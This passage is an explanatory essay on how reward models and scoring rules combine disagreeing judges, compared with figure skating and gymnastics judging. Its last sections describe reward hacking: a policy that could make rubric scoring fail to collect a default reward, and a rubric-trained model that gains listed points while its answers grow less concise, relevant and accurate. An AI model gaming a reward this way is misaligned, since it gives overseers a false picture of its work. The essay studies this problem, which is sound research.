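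In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified all the rules with this property, assuming that a rule uses only the judges' favourite results, treats the judges equally and never picks a result that everyone would want to change in the same direction. For nine judges, every such rule takes the median of their nine marks and eight fixed marks chosen in advance. Four fixed marks of 0 and four of 10 cancel out, leaving the ordinary median. Six fixed marks of 0 and two of 10 give the third-lowest of the judges' marks. Designers who mainly fear inflated marks might prefer this rule, since seven judges would have to collude to push the result as high as they liked. However, three could push it as low as they liked.

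Judges can still give biased scores under Moulin's result. A judge who wants a former pupil to score as highly as possible does best under the median by giving a 10, because that is the result the judge prefers. The guarantee also covers only one number at a time. A skating score adds up many numbers, so a judge who expects colleagues to undervalue a couple's lifts may overmark their spin to compensate.

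### Majority judgment and its limits

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki extended the median to whole competitions in 2007, in a method they called majority judgment. Judges grade every competitor on a shared scale, and the competitor with the highest median wins. If competitors tie, the method removes one median grade from each and compares the new medians, repeating until they differ. With an even number of grades, the lower of the two middle ones counts as the median. Suppose five judges give dance A 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and dance B 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. Both medians are 8. After removing one 8 from each, A's median is still 8 but B's is 7, so A wins.

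Balinski and Laraki showed that using medians makes it harder for a judge to reverse a result. Suppose A's median is higher than B's, but one judge marked B above A and wants B to win. The judge can lower A's median only if their mark for A is at or above it, and can raise B's only if their mark for B is at or below it. Both conditions can't hold, because the judge would then have marked A above B. The judge can therefore change at most one of the medians in B's favor, whereas with means they could lower A's and raise B's at once.

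But majority judgment can also choose the option that nearly every judge scores lower. Suppose four judges score A at 9 and B at 10, one scores A at 8 and B at 7, and four score A at 5 and B at 6. Eight of the nine prefer B, and B's mean is higher by 0.78, but A wins because its median is 8 and B's is 7.

When a rule chooses one winner from the judges' rankings, some judge can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking, unless one judge always decides the winner. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this in the 1970s for rules under which at least three competitors can win and judges may rank them in any order.

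For example, suppose each judge votes for one dance. Four vote for the tango and four for the waltz, and a tie would go to the tango. The ninth judge likes the folk dance best and the waltz second. If the ninth judge votes honestly for the folk dance, the tango wins, so the judge does better by voting for the waltz.

The median avoids this problem for a single mark because single-peaked preferences exclude most rankings. A judge whose favourite result is 7 can't prefer 9 to 8. Dances have no such natural order, so a judge may rank three of them in any order. The theorem only shows that opportunities to manipulate exist, and rules can still differ greatly in how often these arise and how much a judge gains from them.

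### What the robot learns from each rule

In the earlier example of three dances, four judges gave the tango a 9 because of a former pupil and five gave it a 6. The judges split by taste on the waltz, with five giving it a 9 and four giving it a 5, and all nine gave the folk dance a 7.

| Dance | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tango | 7.33 | 7.29 | 6 |
| Waltz | 7.22 | 7.29 | 9 |
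| Folk dance | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7 |

The median completely removes the bias from the tango's score, because the biased judges are a minority. But it gives the waltz a 9, as if the four judges who disliked it had loved it. If a fifth judge also had a tie to the choreographer, the tango's median would be 9 too. The median therefore works best when most judges are unbiased and share a standard.

Trimming or taking the median offers much less protection against a small, steady bias, such as that of the judge who adds 0.09 marks for every high kick. If the other eight judges always gave identical marks, either method would remove this bias entirely. But if each judge's marks also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the kick-loving judge's mark will be the middle one on about one dance in nine, and raising it slightly will then raise the median by the same amount. Averaged over many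 dances, a small bonus therefore raises the median by a ninth of its size, just as it raises the mean.

Larger bonuses have somewhat less effect on the median, so the rule helps a little. A robot learns to do nine kicks from the mean and about eight from the trimmed mean or the median, still twice as many as the other judges want.

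## Combining disagreeing judges in a reward model

Most reward models learn from choices between two outputs, so there are no marks to trim or median to take. Pooling all the judges' choices still amounts to a voting rule, though designers rarely choose it deliberately. This rule can rank another dance above the one most judges prefer.

### The voting rule inside a pooled reward

Suppose 60 percent of a large pool of judges rank dance A first, B second and C third, while the other 40 percent rank B first, C second and A third. A beats both B and C by 60 percent to 40. B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its average win rate is 70 percent, compared with 60 percent for A and 20 percent for C.

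If designers compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives B a reward of 0.62, A a reward of 0.31 and C a reward of −0.93. The fitted model predicts that 58 percent of judges prefer B to A, but only 40 percent do.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the general result that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks dances by their average win rate. This assumes unlimited data, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each dance any number. The ranking is the same as the Borda count, which gives two points to each judge's first choice, one to the second and none to the last.

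The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each dance's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. A dance with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so the dance with more actual wins must have the higher reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the identity between predicted and actual wins to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

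The order of A and B depends on C, a dance that nobody prefers to B. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. If software draws both dances in each comparison at random, B comes first only while C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. As the robot learns to avoid C during continued training, fewer new comparisons include it, and a reward model fitted to those comparisons will eventually put A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a related objection to the whole analogy with voting: an election has a fixed list of candidates, but a policy's outputs are practically unlimited and change while people are judging them.

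Near-duplicates have a similar effect. If the recordings include three extra versions of A that judges consider equal to it, C is only one of six dances, and A overtakes B although no judge's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues expect this problem to be common with language models, which can express the same answer in many ways. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a 2025 remedy that reweights the Bradley-Terry fit so that extra copies of an output have little influence.

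### For and against the Borda count

One can reasonably argue for B because no judge ranks it last, while 40 percent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over the strong support of a narrow majority.

The Borda count can also match a ranking by average utility, where utility is how much a judge likes an output. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a pooled reward ranks outputs this way if judges' utilities vary around the average in the same way for every output. This condition is plausible when the variation comes from random inconsistency, but less so when it comes from taste, since a risky dance usually divides judges more than a cautious one.

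The main objection to choosing B is that it loses to A head to head. A beats every rival this way, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, and many of them think a good rule should choose such an option. The pooled reward ranks B above A because of the judges' views of C.

A second objection is that the Borda count ignores how strongly judges prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information lowers utility by 0.1 units for 80 percent of users and raises it by 1 unit for the other 20 percent. Mentioning the grants then raises average utility by 0.12 units, but 80 percent of comparisons favor leaving them out, so the Borda count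 and majority rule both choose the response with lower average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options by average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has.

Routine data cleaning can also change the rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the judges' split on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward model. The fitted model then ranks outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first.

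### Eight rules on the same three dances

Some of the alternatives below need only the judges' choices, and others need a separate reward for each group. For the latter, suppose each group gives its favourite dance a reward of 1, its second choice 0.5 and its last choice 0.

| Rule | What it maximises or requires | What the robot dances |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | Average win rate | B |
| Pooled reward fitted to majority verdicts | Head-to-head contests won | A |
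| MaxMin-RLHF | Average reward of the worst-off group | A a third of the time, B two thirds |
| Nash learning | No rival policy wins more than half of comparisons | A |
| Leximax Copeland | Follows unanimous verdicts, then majorities | A |
| Mean of separate rewards | Average reward across judges | B |
| Median of separate rewards | Reward given by the middle judge | A |
| Minimum of separate rewards | Lowest reward any group gives the dance | B |

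### Raising the worst-off group's reward

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy for whichever group of judges it currently serves worst. The algorithm starts with several reward models. It assigns each judge to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its own judges, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the policy to raise that reward.

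If the robot dances A a third of the time and B the rest, both groups in the example average 0.67. Any other mix leaves one of them worse off. The size of the groups doesn't matter, so the result would be the same if the smaller group were 4 percent of judges.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on simulated disagreement. In one experiment, GPT-2, a small language model, continued film reviews. A simulated 80 percent majority preferred positive reviews, as judged by a classifier, and a 20 percent minority preferred short ones, as measured by a length count. A single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences were compatible, though, so this was an easier problem than choosing between A and B.

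In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. With ten majority users for every minority user, it predicted 72 percent of the majority's choices and only 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the untrained model's, judging by each group's preferences. Across three pairs of groups, policies trained on the ten-to-one data won 45 to 46 percent of comparisons when judged by the minority's preferences, while MaxMin-RLHF won 56 to 60 percent. With only 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, but the gap appeared in all three pairs. This is good evidence that the method protects a simulated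 minority, but weak evidence that it would do the same for experts, who rarely fall into such distinct groups.

A deeper problem is that MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' reward levels, which Bradley-Terry does not determine. Adding 1 to all of the minority's rewards would make the robot dance only A, and subtracting 1 would make it dance only B, though neither change would affect any predicted choice. Designers therefore have to decide what counts as equal satisfaction for both groups, for instance by setting each group's average reward for the same reference dances to zero.

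The method also gives great power to any group that is hard to please. If some judges answer at random, the algorithm may put them in their own group with an almost constant reward. Whenever that group is the worst off, training has nothing to improve. Ghafouri and colleagues make the general point that designers should check whether answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They suggest using methods for diverse values only on answers that pass.

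*MPO* (2025) adds practical costs. Designers have to train several reward models, and balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and expensive.

### A policy that no rival beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward for each output with a preference model, which takes two outputs and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training then looks for a policy whose outputs win at least half of comparisons, on average, against those of any other policy. Two copies of this policy competing against each other are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could win more often by switching to another policy.

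The algorithm approximates it by repeatedly comparing an output from the current policy with one from an opponent, such as a blend of the current and starting policies. The preference model's result for each comparison is the reward.

The Nash policy in the example always dances A, because any policy that sometimes danced B or C would lose to one that always danced A. How often C appears in the comparisons no longer matters. The preference model learns directly that A beats B, instead of inferring their order from how each does against other dances. But 40 percent of judges always get the dance they like least.

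*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that Nash learning chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one, and produces a mixture when majority preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. In terms of dances, 32 percent of judges prefer the waltz to the tango, 34 percent prefer the tango to the folk dance, and 34 percent prefer the folk dance to the waltz. A policy that maximises a pooled reward performs only the tango, because the group that objects to it is slightly smaller than the other two. The Nash policy performs the tango and the waltz 34 percent of the time each and the folk dance 32 percent.

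A small change in the groups changes the Nash mixture only slightly, but can switch the pooled reward's choice from the tango to the waltz. How much this matters in practice depends on how often expert panels have cycles. The graphic designers in the *TASTE* study produced cycles less often than random rankings would, which suggests that on such panels Nash learning will mostly choose what the majority prefers.

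Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text, using a language model to choose between summaries. Their experiments therefore don't show how the method handles disagreement among experts about art.

### Rules chosen by their axioms

One can also start from the properties, or axioms, that a rule should satisfy. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested reward learning against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires the reward to rank A above B if every judge prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

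In the example, majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so the second axiom requires the order A, B, C. The pooled reward satisfies the first axiom because it ranks B above C, but it violates the second.

Ge and colleagues showed that a fitted reward can contradict a unanimous preference when it is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the timing and height of kicks. The Bradley-Terry fit uses one set of weights for all the comparisons, so weights that reduce the total error on many disputed pairs may reverse a pair on which everyone agrees. The proof covers a broad class of fitting methods, so replacing the logistic formula with another common one would not help. The theorem doesn't cover most reward models, which are neural networks that learn their features as well as the weights.

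Fitting the weights to majority verdicts can achieve majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues proved that any weighted-sum rule that uses only majority verdicts must sometimes violate unanimity. Their solution, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, first rules out every ranking that contradicts a unanimous verdict. Among the remaining rankings that some set of weights can produce, it then places the dance with the most head-to-head wins as high as possible, then the dance with the next most, and so on.

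This satisfies both axioms, but they concern only the order of the dances. Policy training also depends on the gaps between rewards, because the robot may have to choose between a reliable B and a risky attempt at A that could turn into C. The rule provides no principled way to set the size of those gaps.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm that also accepts incomplete rankings and majority cycles. On synthetic and real preference data, the algorithm violated the two axioms less often than a Bradley-Terry fit with the same features, but it can still violate them. How to run it efficiently on many outputs is still an open question.

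### Separate reward models for each judge

Designers can put off choosing a rule by fitting one reward model to each judge, or to each group, and combining the results afterwards. They can then change the rule without collecting new data. Of these three combinations, only the mean always responds to how strongly every judge feels. In the example, the mean gives B 0.7 and A 0.6. If A's supporters gave B 0.2 instead of 0.5, B's mean would fall to 0.52 and A would come first.

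Separate Bradley-Terry fits do not measure judges' strength of feeling on a common scale. Suppose two judges think A is better than B, but one chooses A 95 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. Their fitted reward gaps between A and B are 2.94 and 0.41, so the first judge has about seven times as much influence on the mean. The first judge's greater consistency may reflect a stronger preference or just more careful judging. Dividing each judge's rewards by their spread makes the judges' influence more equal, but also removes any real difference in how much they care.

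A lower bound scores each dance by the judges who liked it least. It picks the folk dance from the tango, waltz and folk dance that nine judges marked earlier, though neither the mean nor the median puts that dance first. MaxMin-RLHF instead considers how well a whole policy does for each group, so a good evening for a group can make up for a bad one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a lower bound without knowing who the judges were. Their model outputs a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number, and learns this range from how divided the choices are. They used human comparisons of chatbot answers, in which people chose the more helpful answer half the time and the less harmful one the other half. They then tested the reward models on prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary pooled reward model scored the harmful answer higher than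 a safe one 25 percent of the time. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range reduced this to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

The conflict in this human data is real, but the researchers created it by merging two sets of instructions. They did not test differences of taste or train a policy on the result. The rule also suits judgments of harm better than judgments of art. It makes sense to let the most worried judges veto an answer if they may have noticed a danger, but a similar veto over dances would exclude anything that a few judges strongly dislike.

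Training a separate model for each judge takes a lot of data from each one. On app screens, which are closer to an aesthetic task, personal models barely outperformed a pooled one. Errors in the personal models could easily outweigh the benefit of a better rule for combining them.

Predicting the split of opinion needs less data, because each pair can come from a different judge. Li and colleagues trained an AI judge on 50,000 simulated judgments, either ten for each of 5,000 prompts or one for each of 50,000 prompts. The mean squared error was 27 percent higher with ten judgments per prompt. The training method also differed, so the comparison only suggests that designers should spread judgments over many prompts.

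### How much average utility a rule can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how badly each rule can serve the average person. They define a rule's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the rule produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the rule's policy may deliver only half the average utility that was possible.

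Their analysis assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses by a Bradley-Terry model of their own. A number β measures how sharply choices follow utilities. At β = 5, someone who values one dance at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99 percent of the time. With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of Nash learning is at most

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

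This expression is 2.5 at β = 5, so the Nash policy achieves at least 39 percent of the best possible average utility. If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee better when there are many options. For a pooled reward, the proven limit is the square of this expression, or 6.4, which guarantees only 16 percent. The pooled reward's true worst case may be milder, but for large β it is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's.

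Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons understate strong preferences. Suppose β is 5 and 20 percent of people value dance A at 1 and every other dance at 0. The other 80 percent value A at 0 and every other dance at 0.1. Every dance, including A, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so no rule that uses only win rates can tell A from the others. Yet A's average utility is 0.20, while each other dance's is 0.08.

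The gap between the rules widens when designers keep the policy close to its starting point, as they usually do to stop it from exploiting errors in the reward model. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but the distortion of a pooled reward can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve a dance that the robot is hardly allowed to perform. The rewards of the other dances then mainly reflect how they compare with that dance, and may rank them badly against each other.

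In their construction, Gölz and colleagues compare dances that differ greatly from those the starting policy performs. They leave open whether the exponential loss can occur when designers draw the comparisons from the starting policy. Their result is a strong reason to compare dances the robot can perform, but a weaker reason to give up pooled rewards.

A worst-case guarantee also doesn't determine which rule is better for a given panel. With the utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 used above, B has the higher average utility, so the pooled reward does better than Nash learning.

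### How one judge can gain by misreporting

A pooled reward gives judges a reason to lie about dances they don't expect to win. Judges who want A to beat B could claim to prefer C to B. B's average win rate falls by half a percentage point for every 1 percent of judges who do this, so A takes first place once slightly more than a third of its supporters, or a fifth of all judges, lie this way.

On a small panel, one judge can change the outcome by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two judges, restated here in terms of dance. The first judge cares only about timing and the second only about expression. Dance A scores 0.5 for each quality, while dance B scores 0.75 for timing and 0 for expression. If both judges are honest, A wins with a total utility of 1 against B's 0.75.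 If the first judge pretends to dislike expression as much as they like timing, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first judge's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

MaxMin-RLHF can be manipulated with the same lie. Suppose the second judge values both qualities at half a point each. If both judges are honest, the algorithm chooses A, which gives each of them 0.5. If the first judge pretends to dislike expression, A appears to give that judge nothing, so the algorithm switches to B to raise the lowest score.

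One judge's false report can do almost total damage. Suppose one dance pleases every judge but one, and another is nearly worthless but full of hand flourishes, which nobody cares about. The remaining judge slightly prefers the second dance and can claim to love flourishes. If the rule adds up the reported rewards, a strong enough claim will outweigh everyone else's honest preferences.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method strategyproof if no judge can gain by misreporting. They proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k judges achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. The proof recasts reward learning as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves only rules that let one judge decide or restrict the choice to two options. If one judge decides, the result may satisfy only that judge.

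Their alternative, the pessimistic median, first estimates how much weight each judge gives each feature of a dance. It then takes the median weight for each feature separately and chooses the policy that performs best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

This works only if the policy can vary every feature independently. In the two-judge example, lying helped the first judge because each dance had a fixed combination of timing and expression, so rejecting expression led to better timing. If the robot could choose any combination of the two, the first judge would gain nothing by rejecting expression. Real dances often involve such trade-offs, since a harder jump is usually harder to time.

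If the assumption holds, the most a judge can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each judge makes, so four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. Each judge's comparisons must also cover the full range of things the robot might do, including dances it would perform only if a judge lied. The guarantee covers only a judge acting alone, so it does not protect against a majority that colludes.

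The method gives up some average utility even when every judge is honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss by a term proportional to √(d/k), where k is the number of judges, plus an estimation error that shrinks with more data. With a panel of nine, the first term is too large for the bound to guarantee a small loss.

Their proof also assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight in a large panel, which is true only if tastes are fairly symmetrical. Suppose 60 percent of judges slightly dislike high kicks, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 percent love them, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, so more kicks would raise average utility. But the median stays at −0.1 however many judges join, so the robot learns to avoid kicks. A method that resists exaggeration by ignoring claims of strong feeling will ignore true claims as well as false ones.

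### Bland work and lost variety

Artists often object that averaging many opinions produces bland work, and the Borda count can have this effect. Suppose the judges rank a hundred dances, and half of them rank a risky dance first while the other half rank it last. That dance wins 50 percent of its comparisons on average. A dance that every judge ranks fortieth wins 61 percent, so the pooled reward is higher for it than for the risky dance.

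The mean of the judges' marks also tends to favor bland dances, and a lower bound favors them more strongly. Majority rules avoid this. If 51 percent of judges ranked the risky dance first and 49 percent ranked it last, it would be the Condorcet winner. A Nash policy would then perform only that dance, and nearly half of the robot's audience would be unhappy every time.

Loss of variety is a separate problem, which arises even if the reward ranks every dance correctly. In standard training, a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Halpern and colleagues give the policy that results in the ideal case:

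share of a dance ∝ starting share × e^(t × reward)

Here t measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If the robot starts by performing A, B and C equally often, training on the fitted rewards with t = 1 gives 38 percent A, 51 percent B and 11 percent C. With t = 10, B rises to 95 percent and C disappears. Stopping early therefore preserves variety, but it also keeps some of C, which everyone considers worse than B. Stronger training removes C, but also most of A, the favourite of 60 percent of judges.

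The empirical evidence is less direct than this arithmetic. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, keeping only the most accepted answer to each prompt would have discarded 54 percent of all acceptances, but participants accepted so many answers that a loss of about half was inevitable. The study also did not train a model. The film-review experiment did train policies, and one group's preference disappeared from the output, but the judges were simulated. A direct test for art would be to train one policy on pooled expert choices and another on a rule that preserves disagreement, then compare the quality and variety of their output.

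Designers who want variety can ask for it explicitly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes making a policy reflect the judges' preferences in proportion to how many hold them. In the example, the robot would dance A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. Every judge would sometimes see their favourite, but the minority would see their least favourite dance most of the time. If the robot could identify the viewer, a personalised reward could let it perform each viewer's favourite every time.

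## Separating rules from taste

A good recording can settle whether the robot fell or landed on the beat, but not how expressive its dance was. Designers who separate these two kinds of question can measure the facts and ask judges only about the rest. Skating and gymnastics both split their scores roughly this way two decades ago, so there is now good evidence on how fully the two can be separated.

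### How two sports divided the score

From about 1900, skating judges gave each performance two marks from 0.0 to 6.0, one for technical merit and one for artistic impression. The single technical mark covered every jump and spin. After the scandals of 1998 and 2002, the ISU replaced this system with a points code, first at the Grand Prix events of the 2003–04 season and then everywhere. Like today's version, the code divided the work between a technical panel and judges, but the judges then graded execution from −3 to +3 and marked five components instead of three.

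In gymnastics, a factual mistake helped prompt the reform. At the 2004 Olympics in Athens, judges gave the South Korean gymnast Yang Tae-young's parallel bars routine a start value of 9.9 when its difficulty entitled him to 10. The missing tenth would have turned his all-around bronze into gold. In 2006, FIG replaced the maximum score of 10 with two scores. One panel adds up the difficulty of the elements, with no upper limit, and another starts from 10 and deducts points for faults in execution. Judges deduct for weak artistry on the women's beam and floor as part of execution, and there is no separate artistic score.

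Separating rules from taste doesn't prevent factual errors, but it makes them easier to find and correct, because a coach can point to a specific element the judges missed, which isn't possible with an artistic mark. At the 2024 Olympics, the coach of the American gymnast Jordan Chiles argued that judges hadn't credited one of her elements. A review raised her difficulty score by 0.1, which moved her from fifth to third. The Romanian delegation then objected that the coach had filed the inquiry four seconds late, according to Standaert's *AI is coming to Olympic judging* (2026).

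### Favouritism on both sides of the split

If favouritism depends on discretion, it should affect grades and components but not base values, which come from a table. Zitzewitz found that, in skating events from 2003 to 2009, skaters with a compatriot on the judging panel got higher grades and higher marks on all five components, but their base values and deductions for obvious faults were no different. The advantage was larger on the more subjective marks.

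Yet the advantage in total scores, relative to the differences between skaters, was slightly larger under the points code than before the reform. Base values and deductions accounted for about half of the variation in total scores, which should have diluted any bias in the other half, but the bias in the judges' technical marks grew. The ISU had also made judges anonymous by then, so the points code may not have caused the increase.

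More recent data suggest that favouritism also affects the factual half. Liu and Shen found that skaters scored 0.37 percent of the scale higher when the technical controller, who leads the technical panel, came from their own country. The figure was 0.86 percent at major championships and the Olympics. A compatriot judge adds more, 1.86 percent across all events, but a plain average with eight other judges reduces this to about 0.21 percent. The controller's calls change the base value itself, so a compatriot controller seems to help a skater nearly twice as much as a compatriot judge.

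That estimate is imprecise, and under a stricter statistical check it is significant only at the 10 percent level. Zitzewitz found no effect of compatriot controllers in the earlier period. Still, a premium here would not be surprising, because even when a table fixes the value of a quadruple Lutz, a person has to decide whether the skater completed all four turns. The ISU already keeps the leading skaters' federations off the technical panel, which should limit the effect on medals.

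The components of the artistic half also differ in how subjective they are. Liu and Shen generally found the smallest compatriot premium on skating skills and the largest on composition. Classifying every quality as either fact or taste hides these differences.

### When hard jumps raise artistic marks

A split score can also fail because one half influences the other. In difficulty bias, which is related to the halo effect, judges give a harder programme higher marks for execution or artistry than they would otherwise give the same quality of skating.

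In *Technical and Program Component scores frozen together*, Cheng and Gonzalez compared skaters' element scores with their component scores at 208 competitions in the 2018–19 season. In every discipline, element scores accounted for at least 89 percent of the variation in component scores. The figure was highest in ice dance, at 94 percent, even though ice dance has no jumps.

This is weak evidence of bias because the sample runs from beginners to world champions. Champions perform harder elements and have better skating skills than beginners, so the two scores would rise together even if judges judged each independently. The element score also includes the judges' own grades of execution, so a generous panel would raise both.

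Studies of a narrower group address the question more directly. Cheng and Gonzalez cite two analyses of the world gymnastics championships, one by Morgan and Rotthoff and one by Rotthoff alone, in which gymnasts with harder elements received higher execution scores. But even at that level, the scores may be higher because the strongest gymnasts both attempt harder elements and make fewer mistakes. In skating, Zitzewitz found almost no correlation between base value and grades of execution within a round. Harder elements are easier to get wrong, though, so a bias in their favour could be offsetting the effect of extra mistakes on the grades.

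A robot allows a much cleaner test. Designers can make two recordings that differ only in one jump, hard in the first and easy in the second, and show each to a different group of judges. If the judges who saw the hard jump give higher marks for expression in a later, identical passage, the jump must have influenced their marks.

### Measuring gymnasts with cameras

Gymnastics has automated more of the factual half of judging than skating has. Fujitsu and FIG have been developing the Judging Support System since 2017. It tracks the positions of a gymnast's head, limbs and joints so that software can determine whether the gymnast completed an element. Early versions used laser sensors, and later ones use cameras. Communications of the ACM reports that FIG used the system on pommel horse, vault and rings at the 2019 World Championships and on all ten apparatus at the 2023 championships. People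 still gave the scores in 2023, but officials could consult the system when a gymnast contested a score or when judges and their supervisor disagreed widely.

Machine checks can change how people judge. Economists studying Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system that can overrule tennis umpires, found that umpires' mistake rate fell by 8 percent after it was introduced. But the umpires made more mistakes in some situations, which the researchers suspect was a reaction to the pressure.

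Standaert reports several concerns from a study of judges, gymnasts, coaches and fans. Software trained mainly on men's performances may penalise other body types. It can also be too exact, deducting for an angle that is off by a few degrees, which no human judge would see. A robot's designers could easily repeat this mistake with a reward that keeps rising as timing errors shrink from 20 milliseconds to 2. The policy may then sacrifice visible expression for precision that the judges cannot notice. The designers can avoid this by giving full credit whenever an error is too small for the judges to notice.

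The case for leaving artistry to people holds even if software scores it well. Software's score for artistry, like a reward model's output, is a prediction of what people would say. That prediction can only be checked against the judges' opinions, so it can't settle a dispute between them the way a measured joint angle can show that a judge was wrong about a leg position.

Predictions are also least reliable for work unlike anything in the training data. At the 2025 X Games, an AI system scored snowboarders alongside the official judges. Critics worried that it would misjudge new tricks, which judges and crowds often value highly. The organisers have not published a comparison of the two sets of scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the critics were right.

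### Criteria checked by an AI judge

Few qualities of a story or a chatbot's answer are as easy to measure as a joint angle. Researchers have therefore tried an intermediate approach, in which a person or a language model writes a list of criteria, called a rubric, and an AI judge decides which of them each output meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, developed the method for medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. The usual reward is the share of available points:

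reward = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the output meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot's rubric gives 4 points for staying on the beat and 1 point for each of six decorative moves. A dance that stays on the beat and includes one of the moves earns 5 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.5.

The AI judge can also award partial marks. In *Writer-R1* (2026), each criterion has its own maximum, and the reward is the total score divided by the sum of the maximums. If the scoring fails, the text receives a default reward of 0.4. This keeps training running, but a policy that usually scores below 0.4 could raise its reward by writing text that makes the scoring fail.

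Criteria can convey at least some matters of style, and results on creative writing have been good by the tests researchers have used. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, assembled more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both. After training, their model's score rose from 77.8 to 81.9 on one creative writing test and from 75.7 to 80.1 on a broader writing test. One rubric described a plain narrative style, with short sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion, and penalized writing that sounded preachy or artificial.

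In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, an AI judge compares pairs of outputs, and its criteria change during training so that the policy can't exploit a fixed list. The trained model's creative writing beat the original model's in 70.5 percent of comparisons. Other methods stopped improving or collapsed within a few hundred training steps, but this one was still improving after 1,000.

### Collecting points for listed items

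Once a list determines the score, competitors and policies may collect the listed points and neglect everything else. The ISU anticipated this in 2003, when it said that limits on the number of jumps would keep skating from turning into "jumping contests".

The points still favour risky jumps. At the 2025–26 values, a quadruple Lutz is worth 11.50 points and a triple Lutz 5.90. A skater who completes four turns, falls and gets −5 from every judge keeps 5.75 points, or 4.75 after the one-point deduction for the fall. That is 1.15 less than a triple with a neutral grade, while a landed quadruple scores 5.60 more than the triple. On these points alone, the quadruple is worth attempting if the skater lands it more than about one time in six. A fall can also lower the component marks, so the true threshold is somewhat higher.

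Pressure from competitors can also change the table of values. At the 2010 Olympics, Evan Lysacek of the United States won without a quadruple jump, ahead of Russia's Evgeni Plushenko, who landed one. Plushenko and his federation complained, and the ISU later raised the points for quadruples. When Nathan Chen won the 2019 world title, jumps supplied 44.5 percent of the points in his free skate, by Cheng and Gonzalez's count. This shows how strongly the table can affect what skaters practise, though not that artistry declined, since skaters also earn points for artistry through the components.

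For AI policies, there is more direct evidence that qualities a rubric leaves out get worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics and had three stronger models compare its answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On 7-point scales, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 2.91 points less concise, 1.10 less relevant and 0.85 less accurate.

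This may be because about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Experts can list the facts an answer should mention much more easily than they can list all the ways it could mislead someone.

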